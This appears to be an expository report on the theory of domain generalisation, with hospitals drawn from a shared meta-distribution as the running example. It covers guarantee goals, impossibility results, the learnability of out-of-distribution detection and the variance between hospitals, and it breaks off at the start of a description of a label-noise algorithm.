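# Generalising to new hospitals drawn from the same meta-distribution: guarantees, assumptions and impossibility results

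## What does it mean for a new hospital to come from the same meta-distribution?

Domain generalisation is the branch of machine learning concerned with models that are trained on data from several sources and then used on a new source that supplied none. In medicine the sources are often hospitals. For example, a research team might train a model on patient records from a handful of hospitals to predict whether a tumour will return, then use it at another hospital. Much of the theory assumes that the training hospitals and the new hospital are independent random draws from a single probability distribution over hospitals. Researchers call this distribution a meta-distribution because each draw from it is itself a distribution over patients.

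### Why a model that works at one hospital can fail at another

Data differ between hospitals for mostly ordinary reasons. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, list differences in the methods and chemical batches that laboratories use for specimens, and in the diet, environmental exposure and genes of populations. *Human Knowledge Integrated Multi-modal Learning for Single Source Domain Generalization* (2026) reports that classifiers for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, lose accuracy sharply when scanners, demographics or disease prevalence differ between clinics.

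A hospital's data distribution also depends on what its staff do. If the label to predict is a diagnosis code, two hospitals that code borderline kidney injury differently will attach different labels to patients with identical blood results. If the label is death within thirty days, a hospital that treats sepsis an hour earlier than its neighbour weakens the link between an alarming blood value at admission and death, so a model trained on the neighbour's data will overestimate the risk.

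All of these differences can be described as differences between domains, where a domain is a joint distribution $D$ over pairs $(x, y)$. Here $x$ is what the model receives about a patient (laboratory results, vital signs, an image) and $y$ is the true label, 0 or 1. The joint distribution factors as $D(x, y) = D(x)\,D(y \mid x)$, where $D(x)$ describes which patients the hospital sees and $D(y \mid x)$ describes how likely each label is for a patient with given measurements. An older population mainly changes $D(x)$, while a different coding habit changes $D(y \mid x)$. Work on "covariate shift" lets only $D(x)$ vary and holds $D(y \mid x)$ fixed. *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2011) lets both vary, as does the setting described here.

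A domain is therefore a distribution, so a hospital that replaces its scanner strictly becomes a new domain. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) gives each scanner or imaging modality its own joint distribution. Below, however, each hospital counts as one domain.

Dwork and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the "Harvard-Stanford problem". A model $f_H$ trained at Harvard may make more mistakes on Stanford's patients than a model $f_S$ trained at Stanford, and vice versa. This does no harm if each centre uses only its own model, but many people live far from any centre with enough data to train one. *Representation via Representations* (Deng, Ding and colleagues, 2020) considers hospitals A and B, which could pool their data, and a hospital C, where somebody will want to apply the result. Hospital C, which may be small and remote, is the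 subject of the rest of this report.

### The two-level draw

Write $P$ for the meta-distribution. The setting then consists of four steps.

1. Draw $n$ training hospitals $D_1, \dots, D_n$ independently from $P$.
2. From each $D_i$, draw $m$ patients with their labels, independently.
3. Give the $nm$ labelled records to a learning algorithm, which returns one model $h$.
4. Draw a new hospital $D_{\text{new}}$ from $P$ and use $h$ there as it is, with no data from $D_{\text{new}}$, labelled or unlabelled.

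The number $m$ is the same at each hospital only to simplify the mathematics. For example, if a country has 2,000 hospitals and each is equally likely to be selected, $P$ is a uniform distribution over the hospitals' 2,000 distributions. The same hospital can be drawn twice from a finite list, and Deng and colleagues allow for that. The learning algorithm does not know $P$ and receives only the draws.

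This setting has two sample sizes, the number of hospitals and the number of patient records, which are easy to confuse. A million records from ten hospitals are a large sample of patients but a sample of only ten hospitals from the meta-distribution. More records from each hospital make the estimates of those ten distributions more precise, but they don't increase the number of hospitals sampled.

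The new hospital is outside the training distribution at the level of patients, but not at the level of hospitals. Its patient distribution $D_{\text{new}}$ will usually differ from all of $D_1, \dots, D_n$, and it may contain kinds of patients that no training hospital treats. *Learn to Expect the Unexpected* (Garg, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) explicitly allows domains to have different supports, the support being the set of cases that can occur. But the new hospital is drawn from the same meta-distribution as the others, so before anyone looks at the data, each of the $n + 1$ hospitals is equally likely to be the most unusual. A theorem about new hospitals is in this sense an ordinary theorem about generalising from a sample, with hospitals as the data points.

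The assumption allows hospitals to differ widely, since $P$ may range over very different places, but the training hospitals and the new one must all be drawn from the same meta-distribution. The story about remote populations is hard to reconcile with this requirement, because research data come mostly from rich centres. If only university hospitals had a chance of supplying records, a village clinic is not a draw from the meta-distribution that produced the training data, and adding more university hospitals does not change that.

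### Three things one could want from the model

The basic quantity is the hospital error, the probability that the model mislabels a random patient of hospital $D$:

$$\mathrm{err}_D(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[\,h(x) \neq y\,].$$

It counts a missed tumour and a false alarm as one mistake each. No clinician would, but it keeps the theory simple. Since hospital error varies from hospital to hospital, "the model does well at a new hospital" can mean at least three things:

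- the average goal: $\mathbb{E}_{D\sim P}[\mathrm{err}_D(h)]$ is low;
- the most-hospitals goal: $\Pr_{D\sim P}[\mathrm{err}_D(h) \le \tau] \ge 1 - \gamma$, so that at most a share $\gamma$ of new hospitals suffers an error above the threshold $\tau$;
- the every-hospital goal: $\mathrm{err}_D(h) \le \tau$ for every $D$ in $\mathcal{G}$, the family of all hospitals that could occur.

Garg and colleagues study the average goal. Averaging over hospitals and then over patients is the same as averaging over patients drawn from a single mixture of all hospitals, so this goal can be defined without reference to individual hospitals. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, adopt the most-hospitals goal, whose definition still refers to individual hospitals.

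All theorems of this kind also involve a probability $\delta$, which is distinct from $\gamma$. The training hospitals are drawn at random, and an unlucky draw can mislead any algorithm. A typical guarantee therefore states that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of training hospitals, the returned model performs badly at no more than a share $\gamma$ of new hospitals.

A model that meets the every-hospital goal also meets the most-hospitals goal for any $\gamma$. The converse fails because $P$ may select some hospital only once in a million draws. High error at that hospital violates the every-hospital goal but barely affects the other two measures. A low average error gives only a weak guarantee for most hospitals. By Markov's inequality, the share of hospitals with error $\tau$ or more is at most the average error divided by $\tau$. If the average is 0.25 and $\tau$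 is 0.3, up to five in six hospitals could have error at or above the threshold.

Dwork and colleagues give a toy example in which the goals favour different models. Model A mislabels 30% of patients at every hospital. Model B mislabels no patients at half of the hospitals and 50% at the other half, where it does no better than a coin toss.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.30 | 0.25 |
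| Share of hospitals with error above 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Share of hospitals with error above 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Worst hospital error | 0.30 | 0.50 |

B is better on the average goal. A is better on the every-hospital goal, and also on the most-hospitals goal if the threshold $\tau$ is 0.3. If $\tau$ is 0.2, B is better on the most-hospitals goal, because A fails at every hospital and B fails at only half of them. The most-hospitals goal therefore depends on $\tau$, which has to be chosen by clinical judgement because it can't be derived from a theorem.

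Either preference is reasonable. Over 100 hospitals with 1,000 patients each, B makes 25,000 mistakes and A makes 30,000, so a health ministry that wants the fewest mistakes overall could reasonably choose B. But a new hospital without labelled data of its own cannot tell which half it belongs to. If the purpose is to serve places that no study has covered, A looks like the better model to medical staff there, and only the stronger goals take this uncertainty into account.

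### How an algorithm picks a model

An algorithm chooses from a hypothesis class, the set of models it may return, such as all linear scores on twenty laboratory values or all settings of one neural network. If every model in the class is poor, more data will not help. A universal predictor is a model in the class with acceptably low error at every hospital under consideration, though it may not be the best at any of them. In the toy example, A is universal at the level 0.3, even though B has much lower error at half of the hospitals. Much of the later theory concerns what it takes to find a model that does nearly as well as a universal predictor, assuming the class contains one.

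The VC dimension $v$ (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the usual measure of how flexible a class is. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the rules "positive if creatinine exceeds $t$", one for each $t$, can label a single patient either way. But given two patients with different values, no such rule labels only the lower one positive, so $v = 1$. Linear scores on $p$ measurements have $v = p + 1$.

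Flexibility matters because a flexible class can fit a training sample by accident. For a single hospital, a standard bound that Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, restates makes this exact. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over $m$ patients drawn from $D$, every model in the class satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}_D(h) \le \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_D(h) + \sqrt{\frac{32}{m}\left(v \ln\frac{2em}{v} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)},$$

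where $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_D(h)$ is the share of those $m$ patients that $h$ mislabels. For $v = 10$, $m = 100{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$ the square root comes to about 0.19. The constants are loose, as they tend to be in bounds that hold for every possible distribution, and what counts is the shape: the gap shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{v/m}$. The bound concerns further patients of the same hospital. It contains no $n$ and has no bearing on any other hospital.

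With records from several hospitals an algorithm can combine them in more than one way. Pooled training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, puts all patients into one heap and returns the model with the fewest mistakes on the heap. Min-max training computes each model's error at each training hospital separately and returns the model whose worst figure is lowest:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\min_{h}\ \max_{i = 1,\dots,n}\ \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_{D_i}(h).$$

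Min-max training requires labels showing which hospital each patient came from, and these are not always available. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* assumes they are missing, since clinical datasets often lack reliable metadata. Pooled training can do without them. It also gives a hospital with ten times the patients ten times the weight, whereas under min-max training a small hospital can determine the objective just as a large one can.

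In the toy example, suppose the class contains only A and B, and there are ten training hospitals, each with enough patients that the measured errors are practically exact. B's pooled error is half the share of training hospitals at which it fails. Pooled training therefore returns B if B fails at five or fewer of the ten, which happens with probability 62%. The models tie if B fails at six (21%), and pooled training returns A if B fails at seven or more (17%). With more training hospitals, the probability of returning B approaches 1. Dwork and colleagues use the example to show that pooled training can fail at their goal. It does, but B is still the right choice for the average goal.

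Min-max training returns B only if B is perfect at all ten training hospitals, which has probability $2^{-10}$, about one in a thousand. This probability is $\delta$ in its simplest form. For $n$ hospitals it is $2^{-n}$, or about 3% for five hospitals, and it does not depend on the number of patients $m$.

### Where the setting comes from

*Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) credits the two-level draw to papers that Baxter published in 1997 and 2000. Baxter described an "environment" of related tasks, with a distribution $Q$ that controls which tasks a learner is likely to face. His $(n, m)$-sample is the table of $n$ tasks with $m$ examples each that steps 1 and 2 produce. His examples were mostly faces and handwritten characters, but he also mentioned the many diseases that doctors predict from the same pathology tests, where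 a task is a disease rather than a hospital. Baxter's learner differs in its output, which is a whole hypothesis class, and its loss is the average over tasks of the best error available in that class. Finding the good model in the class still requires labelled examples from the new task, which hospital C does not have.

Blanchard, Lee and Scott applied the idea to medicine in 2011, with patients in place of hospitals. They used flow cytometry, which measures individual cells in a blood sample. Each patient's sample yields measurements of thousands of cells, and a specialist marks by hand which cells are, for instance, lymphocytes. The measurements differ between patients for biological and technical reasons, but the general tendencies persist, so they thought it reasonable to assume that each patient's distribution is itself drawn from an underlying distribution. They trained on 10 patients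 and tested on 25 others. Their method uses no labels from the test patients, but it does use each patient's unlabelled cells to adapt its rule to that patient, which step 4 above rules out.

Garg and colleagues used the word "meta-distribution" for this model in their 2020 paper, and also dropped the unlabelled data. Their example is a road-sign classifier that is trained on photographs from Florida, Wyoming and Alabama and must then work in a state it has no photographs of. In the same year, Deng's group described the hospital version, in which hospitals are drawn independently from a distribution over a finite family. They asked whether a signal that predicts well for all populations can be learned even when it is not the best predictor for any one of them. They framed this as a question of fairness, because public research money goes to large centres and its benefits ought to reach remote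 patients.

In 2025, Dwork and colleagues asked how many training hospitals, $n$, are needed for low error at most new hospitals, and tied the answer to a new measure, the domain shattering dimension. Earlier theory had mostly bounded the number of patients, or controlled the error only on average over new domains. The 2026 paper by Dwork and colleagues returns to the case of the remote clinic, dropping the assumption that hospitals are drawn at random and letting an adversary choose both the training hospitals and the new one. Low error at the new hospital can then no longer be guaranteed, so they instead prove a guarantee relative to whatever the training hospitals could have revealed.

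## What is provably impossible without an assumption about new hospitals?

Ordinary learning theory makes few assumptions about the data. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) lists them: the training examples are drawn independently from one distribution, which is unknown and may have any form, and this distribution stays the same between training and use. A new hospital violates the last assumption. Independence can also fail, and the paper gives the example of drug discovery, where researchers choose by hand which compounds to test, so the labelled compounds are not a representative sample. Hospitals are often chosen for research datasets in a similar way.

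The two-level draw restores both conditions for hospitals. A short proof shows that without it, or another assumption that links the new hospital to the old ones, no algorithm can guarantee a low error at the new hospital.

### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose that every training hospital treats only adults and that the new hospital is a children's hospital. Age is part of the record, so no child's record $x$ can occur in the training data. Now compare two worlds that differ only in the children's labels. Let $f$ be any rule, such as "sepsis if lactate is above 4". A child with record $x$ has the label $f(x)$ in World 1 and the opposite label, $1 - f(x)$, in World 2.

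A learning algorithm receives the same training data in both worlds, so it returns the same model $h$. For each child, $h(x)$ equals either $f(x)$ or $1 - f(x)$, and is therefore right in exactly one of the worlds. Hence

$$\mathrm{err}_1(h) + \mathrm{err}_2(h) = \Pr[h(x) \neq f(x)] + \Pr[h(x) = f(x)] = 1,$$

and at least one of the two errors is $1/2$ or more. Neither the number of hospitals $n$ nor the number of patients $m$ appears in the argument. Random choices inside the algorithm don't help, because the identity holds for each outcome of those choices and so also on average. Tossing a coin for each child has an expected error of $1/2$ in both worlds, which means that no algorithm beats the coin in the worst case.

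If a share $q$ of the new hospital's patients are children, the same count over the children shows that the two errors sum to at least $q$, so one of them is at least $q/2$. With $q = 0.1$ this lower bound is 5%, an error rate many hospitals could tolerate.

High lactate does not become a sign of health in childhood, so World 2 is unrealistic, but we know that from physiology and not from the adult records. Other reversals are real. For example, a resting heart rate of 140 is alarming in an adult and normal in a newborn. The proof shows that we cannot rule out failure on children from the adult records alone, though it does not show that a model will fail. Anyone who promises success is therefore relying on something beyond those records. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) comes to the same conclusion: no predictor can come with a guarantee if training and test domains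 may differ arbitrarily.

### When the same patients get different labels

A model's error at the new hospital can be unpredictable even if the hospital treats the same mix of patients as the training hospitals. Suppose $D(x)$ is the same everywhere and only $D(y \mid x)$ varies. In World 1, the new hospital's staff assign diagnosis codes just as the training hospitals' staff do. In World 2, they assign the opposite code to every patient. The model's errors in the two worlds again sum to 1, so a lower error at the training hospitals means a higher error in World 2. A model with 2% error at the training hospitals has 2% error in World 1 and 98% in World 2. A less extreme pair of worlds might differ only in the codes for borderline kidney injury. If such cases make up 10% of patients, the two errors sum to at least 10%.

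Blocking both arguments requires two assumptions, since each blocks only one. Covariate shift, where $D(y \mid x)$ stays fixed, excludes the reversed codes, while the assumption that the training hospitals treat every kind of patient excludes the unseen children. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) accordingly assumes that the training domains together cover all values of the causal features (those that influence the label). It cites a 2021 result by Ahuja and colleagues that without such overlap generalisation is impossible even in a simple linear setting, where extending a straight line beyond the data might have seemed possible.

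### Why more hospitals do not help by themselves

Recruiting more hospitals may not help at all. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork and colleagues give a simple example in which all the observed populations are identical and the unobserved one differs markedly from them. A thousand hospitals with identical populations provide the same information as one hospital with a thousand times as many patients. Adding hospitals helps only if there is reason to expect that another one would reveal a new kind of patient or coding habit.

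Some earlier theorems do guarantee low error on unseen domains. Dwork and colleagues (2025) point out that one of them, from 2018, holds only when the observed domains form a cover of the possible ones, meaning that every possible domain is close to an observed one. Two domains are close if no model in the hypothesis class has very different averages on them. This condition is the kind of assumption about new hospitals that the two-world argument shows to be necessary, but a team cannot check it from the training hospitals alone.

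It also isn't enough to assume that the hypothesis class contains a universal predictor. Suppose the class contains two models $f$ and $g$ that agree on all adults and disagree on all children, and one of them is perfect at every hospital. An algorithm trained only on adult records cannot tell which one it is. This is why Dwork and colleagues settled for a relative guarantee in 2026.

### No hypothesis class is small enough

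In ordinary learning, a small hypothesis class makes up for scarce data. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* whether this also works for unseen domains. Their setting favours the learner in some ways. One true rule from the class labels every input at every hospital without noise, so hospitals cannot differ in their coding habits. The set $\Omega$ of possible inputs is infinite but countable, meaning its members can be put in a list.

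A domain hierarchy is a growing sequence of finite sets of inputs, $\mathcal{X}_1 \subset \mathcal{X}_2 \subset \cdots$, that eventually includes every member of $\Omega$. At level $N$ the learner receives the correct label of every input in $\mathcal{X}_N$. The main example is training on short inputs and testing on long ones, such as training on five-digit addition and testing on six-digit addition. Other examples are populations and demographic subgroups. For hospitals, $\mathcal{X}_N$ could contain every kind of patient that the first $N$ hospitals treat. The learner succeeds at level $N$ if, from that level on, it returns a rule that labels every input in $\Omega$ correctly.

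Yang and colleagues distinguish four goals by what the required number of levels may depend on.

| Goal | The number of levels may depend on | Achievable exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | the true rule and the hierarchy | the class is countable |
| A2 | the hierarchy only | the class is finite |
| A3 | the true rule only | $\Omega$ is finite |
| A4 | neither | $\Omega$ is finite |

The last two rows apply to classes with more than two rules.

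A1 is a weak requirement. A learner can meet it by listing the rules in a fixed order and returning the first one that fits all labels so far. It eventually discards every wrong rule ahead of the true one, because it sees an input that the rule mislabels. But the learner may be right without anyone being able to tell. For example, suppose the class contains "nobody is ill" and, for each patient type $j$, "only type $j$ is ill". If nobody is ill and that rule comes first in the list, the learner is right from the beginning, yet at every finite level infinitely many of the other rules still fit the data. A1 therefore gives a hospital no way to tell whether the training set is large enough.

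A2 does provide such a number once the order in which domains arrive is fixed. It requires a finite class because a finite set of inputs has only finitely many labellings, so at any given level an infinite class must contain two rules that label those inputs identically.

A3 and A4 require a number that holds for every order, which is impossible when $\Omega$ is infinite. The no-free-lunch theorem of Yang and colleagues states that, for any class with at least three rules and any number $M$, there is a hierarchy in which every learner fails to identify some rule in the class by level $M$.

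The proof uses only three of the rules. With two labels, at least two of the three rules agree at every input. Since there are infinitely many inputs and only three pairs of rules, some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. An adversary first reveals $M$ of these inputs. The learner then receives the same labels whichever rule of the pair is true, so it returns the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of the two rules.

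For example, the class might contain "sepsis if lactate is above 4", the same rule with an exception for pregnant patients, and the same rule with an exception for newborns. No number of records from hospitals that treat neither group can distinguish the three rules. A class of three rules has VC dimension at most 1, which makes it among the easiest to learn in ordinary learning theory, so the difficulty comes entirely from which patients appear first.

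Laboratories report values to a limited precision, so the number of possible records is finite, but it can still be too large for this to help much. Twenty laboratory values with 100 possible readings each give $10^{40}$ possible inputs, and by the same counting argument, some two of any three rules must agree on at least a third of these inputs.

### Exact recovery and low error

Exact recovery is a much stricter requirement than any hospital would set. A rule fails if it mislabels a single combination of measurements, even if no patient ever has that combination. Yang and colleagues therefore also consider the weaker requirement of low error under a fixed distribution of patients.

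For one fixed hierarchy, the weaker demand is easy to meet. A learner that fits all labels seen so far can err only on inputs outside $\mathcal{X}_N$, so its error is at most the probability that a patient falls outside this set. That probability shrinks to zero as $N$ grows, for any class. But if the same number of levels must work for every hierarchy, the demand is again impossible to meet, provided that every input has positive probability. Let $\Delta$ be the probability that two rules disagree on a patient, and let the adversary again begin with inputs on which they agree. The learner's errors under the two rules sum to at least $\Delta$, so one of these errors is at least $\Delta/2$.

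How much this matters depends on $\Delta$. If the pregnancy exception affects 2% of patients, the argument forces an error of only 1%, which makes no difference to a hospital with a threshold of $\tau = 0.3$. The theorem gives a positive error that no fixed number of levels removes for all hierarchies, but that error may be clinically trivial. The unavoidable error is large only if the training data are consistent with two rules that disagree on many of the new hospital's patients, as in the children's hospital example.

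Yang and colleagues also replace the hierarchy with random sampling of patients. If the class is finite and every kind of patient has a positive chance of appearing in training, some finite sample size is enough to identify the true rule with high probability. For $K$ rules, where each pair disagrees on at least a share $p$ of the training distribution, the probability that $s$ patients fail to separate them is at most $K(K-1)(1-p)^s$. With three rules and $p = 0.01$, 477 patients bring this below 5%. If the training distribution never produces the patients on whom two rules disagree, then at every sample size, at least one of the two rules gives the learner at least an even chance of exceeding a fixed positive error.

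### What random draws of hospitals leave impossible

Drawing hospitals from the meta-distribution $P$ gives every type of hospital that $P$ can produce a chance to appear. It does not ensure that each type does appear. Suppose that 1% of hospitals under $P$ are of some special type, for instance children's hospitals. The probability that 50 independent draws include none of them is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61.$$

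The two-world argument also applies to the children's hospitals alone. If none of them is among the 50 training hospitals, the training data are the same in both worlds, and the model has an error of at least $1/2$ at a children's hospital in at least one world. The probabilities of such an error in World 1 and World 2 therefore sum to at least 0.61, so one of them is at least 0.30. With 50 training hospitals, it is thus impossible to guarantee an error of at most $\tau$ at every hospital with failure probability at most $\delta = 0.05$, for any $\tau$ below $1/2$.

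With 230 training hospitals this particular obstacle disappears, because half of $0.99^{230}$ is just under 5%. But for a type that makes up one hospital in 10,000, about 23,000 training hospitals are needed. In the earlier example of a country with 2,000 equally likely hospitals, 50 draws leave at least 1,950 unseen. If each hospital may have its own labelling habits, the same calculation gives about 4,600 draws, which is more than twice the number of hospitals because draws can repeat. Since $P$ is unknown, nobody can say how rare the rarest type is. No finite $n$ therefore meets the every-hospital goal for all meta-distributions unless further structure connects the rare hospitals to the common ones.

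Such gaps have little effect on the other two goals, because a type with probability 1% adds at most 0.01 to the average error and takes up at most one percentage point of the share $\gamma$.

### Could the model at least flag unfamiliar patients?

A model that cannot diagnose children might still detect that a child is unlike its training patients and refer the case to a doctor. Fang, Li and colleagues studied this task, called out-of-distribution detection, as a learning problem in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). The training data contain only familiar patients. In use, an unknown share $\pi$ of patients are unfamiliar, and the model must diagnose the familiar ones and flag the rest. Detection is learnable if, as the training sample grows, some algorithm's expected loss approaches the lowest achievable by any model in the class, at a single rate that holds for every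 combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

If all combinations are possible, detection is not learnable for any class that contains at least two different flagging rules, because an unfamiliar disease may produce exactly the same measurements as a familiar one. If a share $\pi$ of patients have such a disease, then, ignoring errors of diagnosis, a model that accepts everybody is wrong about a share $\pi$ of patients and a model that flags everybody is wrong about $1 - \pi$. Flagging everybody is better only if $\pi$ exceeds $1/2$, and the training data contain no information about $\pi$.

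Fang and colleagues turn this observation into a necessary condition. Write $R^{\text{in}}(h)$ for the loss on familiar patients and $R^{\text{out}}(h)$ for the loss on unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable only if, for every $\pi$,

$$\inf_h \left[(1-\pi)R^{\text{in}}(h) + \pi R^{\text{out}}(h)\right] = (1-\pi)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \pi \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h).$$

The loss of any single model is a straight line when plotted against $\pi$. An algorithm that must choose one model before $\pi$ is known can therefore match the best possible loss at every $\pi$ only if the best possible loss is also a straight line. In the example, the best possible loss is the smaller of $\pi$ and $1 - \pi$, which rises to $1/2$ and then falls, while the right-hand side is zero.

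Detection can be unlearnable even if familiar and unfamiliar patients never share the same measurements. This is the case when the class of models has finite VC dimension, contains for every input some model that flags it, and contains models that accept infinitely many inputs. Finite VC dimension, which normally makes a class learnable, is therefore not enough here. For fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Even with finitely many inputs, if the only task is to tell familiar from unfamiliar patients, the class must under mild conditions contain nearly every possible flagging rule for detection to be learnable.

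Fang and colleagues found a more practical exception when only finitely many familiar distributions are possible. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, one model is nearly the best both at diagnosing familiar patients and at flagging patients from every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. In a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues proved similar impossibility results for AUC, the probability that a random familiar patient gets a higher familiarity score than a random unfamiliar one. Because AUC does not depend on $\pi$, not knowing $\pi$ cannot fully explain the impossibility.

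*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the problem by letting the algorithm know $\pi$ and choose any flagging rule, and by letting the number of patients it needs depend on the unknown distribution, so that this number need not be stated in advance. Even then, the absence of overlap is not enough. Infinitely many combinations fit any finite sample, and an algorithm that guards against all of them must flag too many familiar patients. No algorithm achieves an expected loss below $\pi(1-\pi)$ for all combinations. At $\pi = 0.2$ this bound is 0.16, hardly better than the 0.20 from accepting everybody.

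The positive results require stronger assumptions about how familiar patients differ from unfamiliar ones. If the two groups are always more than a known distance apart, an algorithm can accept everyone within that distance of a training patient and reject everyone else. It never accepts an unfamiliar patient, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training sample grows. If the familiar patients also lie within a region of known diameter, a team can state the necessary sample size beforehand. The same holds without the gap if the density of either group is smooth to a known degree, because then little of one group can lie very close to the other.

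Garov and Chaudhuri also consider familiar patients who fill a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the patients' distribution has a density, an algorithm can accept everyone inside the smallest convex region containing the training patients, but nobody can state a sufficient sample size in advance. Without a density, almost all patients might lie on the rim of a disc, and the smallest convex region containing any finite sample would miss nearly the whole rim.

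Whether such conditions hold depends on what the record contains. Body weight separates newborns from adults, but a patient with a rare disease and ordinary blood results may be indistinguishable from the training patients. A detector that examines only measurements also cannot detect that the new hospital codes the same patients differently, because their measurements still resemble those in the training data.

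### Claims ruled out and claims left open

The results rule out the following claims, if nothing further links the hospitals:

- A model will work at any new hospital because its training set contained millions of patients, or thousands of hospitals.
- A sufficiently simple hypothesis class guarantees low error on kinds of patients that no training hospital treats.
- A fixed number of randomly drawn hospitals guarantees low error at every hospital, however rare its type.
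- A detector trained only on familiar patients will flag unfamiliar ones reliably, whatever either group looks like.

They leave these open:

- A model has low error on average, or at most new hospitals, when those hospitals come from the same meta-distribution as the training hospitals.
- A model has low error at every hospital because the training hospitals cover all relevant kinds of patients and the relation between measurements and labels is the same everywhere.
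- A particular model works well at a particular new hospital, which a test on that hospital's labelled patients could confirm.
- A detector reliably flags patients whose measurements lie at a known distance from those of all familiar patients.

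## What does drawing hospitals at random guarantee on average?

If hospitals are independent draws from the meta-distribution $P$, ordinary learning theory gives a guarantee for the average goal. Garg and colleagues prove this by keeping one patient from each training hospital, discarding all other records, and running any standard learning algorithm on the $n$ remaining patients.

We chose the patient kept from hospital $i$ by drawing a hospital from $P$ and then a patient from that hospital. This is the same as drawing one patient from the mixture of all hospitals, $\bar D = \mathbb{E}_{D\sim P}[D]$. The $n$ patients are independent because their hospitals were drawn independently. The average error over new hospitals is the error on this mixture, $\mathrm{err}_{\bar D}(h)$ (see the first section).

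The problem is now the standard one of learning from a sample of size $n$ drawn from the distribution on which the model will be used. Every guarantee for that problem applies, with hospitals in place of patients. If some model in the class makes no mistakes at any hospital, the guarantees for noiseless data hold. If not, the weaker "agnostic" guarantees still ensure that the average error is close to the lowest in the class, without assuming anything about how hospitals differ.

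The drawback is that $n$ replaces $m$ in the bounds. Suppose the class contains 1,000 models. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 95%, every model's measured error is within $\sqrt{\ln(40{,}000)/(2n)}$ of its true average error. For 100 hospitals this margin is 0.23, and a margin of 0.05 requires about 2,120 hospitals, more than the example country has. The VC bound from the first section is even looser. For $v = 10$ and 2,000 hospitals it exceeds 1, so it doesn't rule out any error rate.

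### Is a new hospital out of distribution?

When hospitals are drawn at random and the goal is average performance, the test patient has the same distribution $\bar D$ as each training patient. Papers on domain generalisation usually describe their subject as learning "out of distribution", which is misleading for this goal. If the training sample contains only adults and a child arrives at a new hospital, the child is a rare case under $\bar D$, much like a patient with a rare disease within one hospital.

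This setting differs from the textbook one because patients from the same hospital are statistically dependent. They share a scanner, coding habits and a local population, so a second patient from one hospital adds less information than a patient from another hospital would. The term "out of distribution" applies only to questions about the error at one particular hospital.

### Why hospitals set the precision

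Discarding all but one patient per hospital is wasteful, but the waste is often smaller than it looks. Take a model $h$ that a team fixed before it saw the $n$ hospitals, and let the team estimate its average error from $m$ labelled patients at each. The error at hospital $i$ is $e_i = \mathrm{err}_{D_i}(h)$. Across hospitals these errors have a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma_B^2$. Within hospital $i$, each patient is a coin toss with probability $e_i$ of a mistake, so the measured error there has variance $e_i(1-e_i)/m$. Because the hospitals are independent, the variance of the overall estimate is

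$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{nm}, \qquad \sigma_W^2 = \mathbb{E}[e_i(1-e_i)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \sigma_B^2.$$

More patients per hospital reduce only the second term.

Suppose the average error is 0.2, the standard deviation between hospitals is 0.05, and the team has 10 hospitals with 10,000 patients each. The first term gives a standard error of $0.05/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.016$. The second gives $\sqrt{0.1575/100{,}000} \approx 0.0013$. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only ten hospitals. An analyst who treated the 100,000 patients as independent would report a standard error of 0.0013, which is about twelve times too small.

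| Hospitals | Patients per hospital | Total patients | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.002 |

A hundred hospitals with 100 patients each give a far better estimate than ten hospitals with 10,000 each, using a tenth as many records. In this example, a hospital is never worth more than $0.16/0.0025 = 64$ independent patients, however many records it supplies. This limit would be higher if hospitals differed less, and there would be no limit if they did not differ at all.

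The calculation applies to a single model fixed in advance. When an algorithm uses the same data to choose its model, the bounds must cover every model it could have chosen, but the limit set by the number of hospitals remains. *A General framework for PAC-Bayes Bounds for Meta-Learning* (Rezazadeh, 2022) analyses a related problem in which the learner may still fit a model to labelled data from the new task. The gap between training and test loss has one part due to the finite number of tasks, $n$, and another due to the finite number of examples per task, $m$. One of the paper's bounds on this gap shrinks like $\sqrt{1/n + 1/m}$, which becomes $1/\sqrt{n}$ with unlimited data per task.

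### What the grouping of patients adds

Garg and colleagues found their own reduction "somewhat dissatisfying", since one would hope that more patients per hospital would also reduce the error. They therefore define dataset-efficient learning, in which the required number of hospitals may depend on $\delta$ and the complexity of the problem but not on the target accuracy $\epsilon$. Under this definition, a team that wants a more accurate model needs only more patients from the hospitals it already has. The variance formula shows why this cannot work in general, and the paper's one dataset-efficient result relies on strong assumptions. Two other results use the grouping mainly to make computation tractable.

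The first of these concerns label noise. Suppose one true rule holds everywhere, but clerks enter wrong labels at random, at 5% of patients in one hospital and 30% in another. The rate stays below a known bound under $1/2$ and does not depend on the patient within a hospital. The algorithm has three steps:

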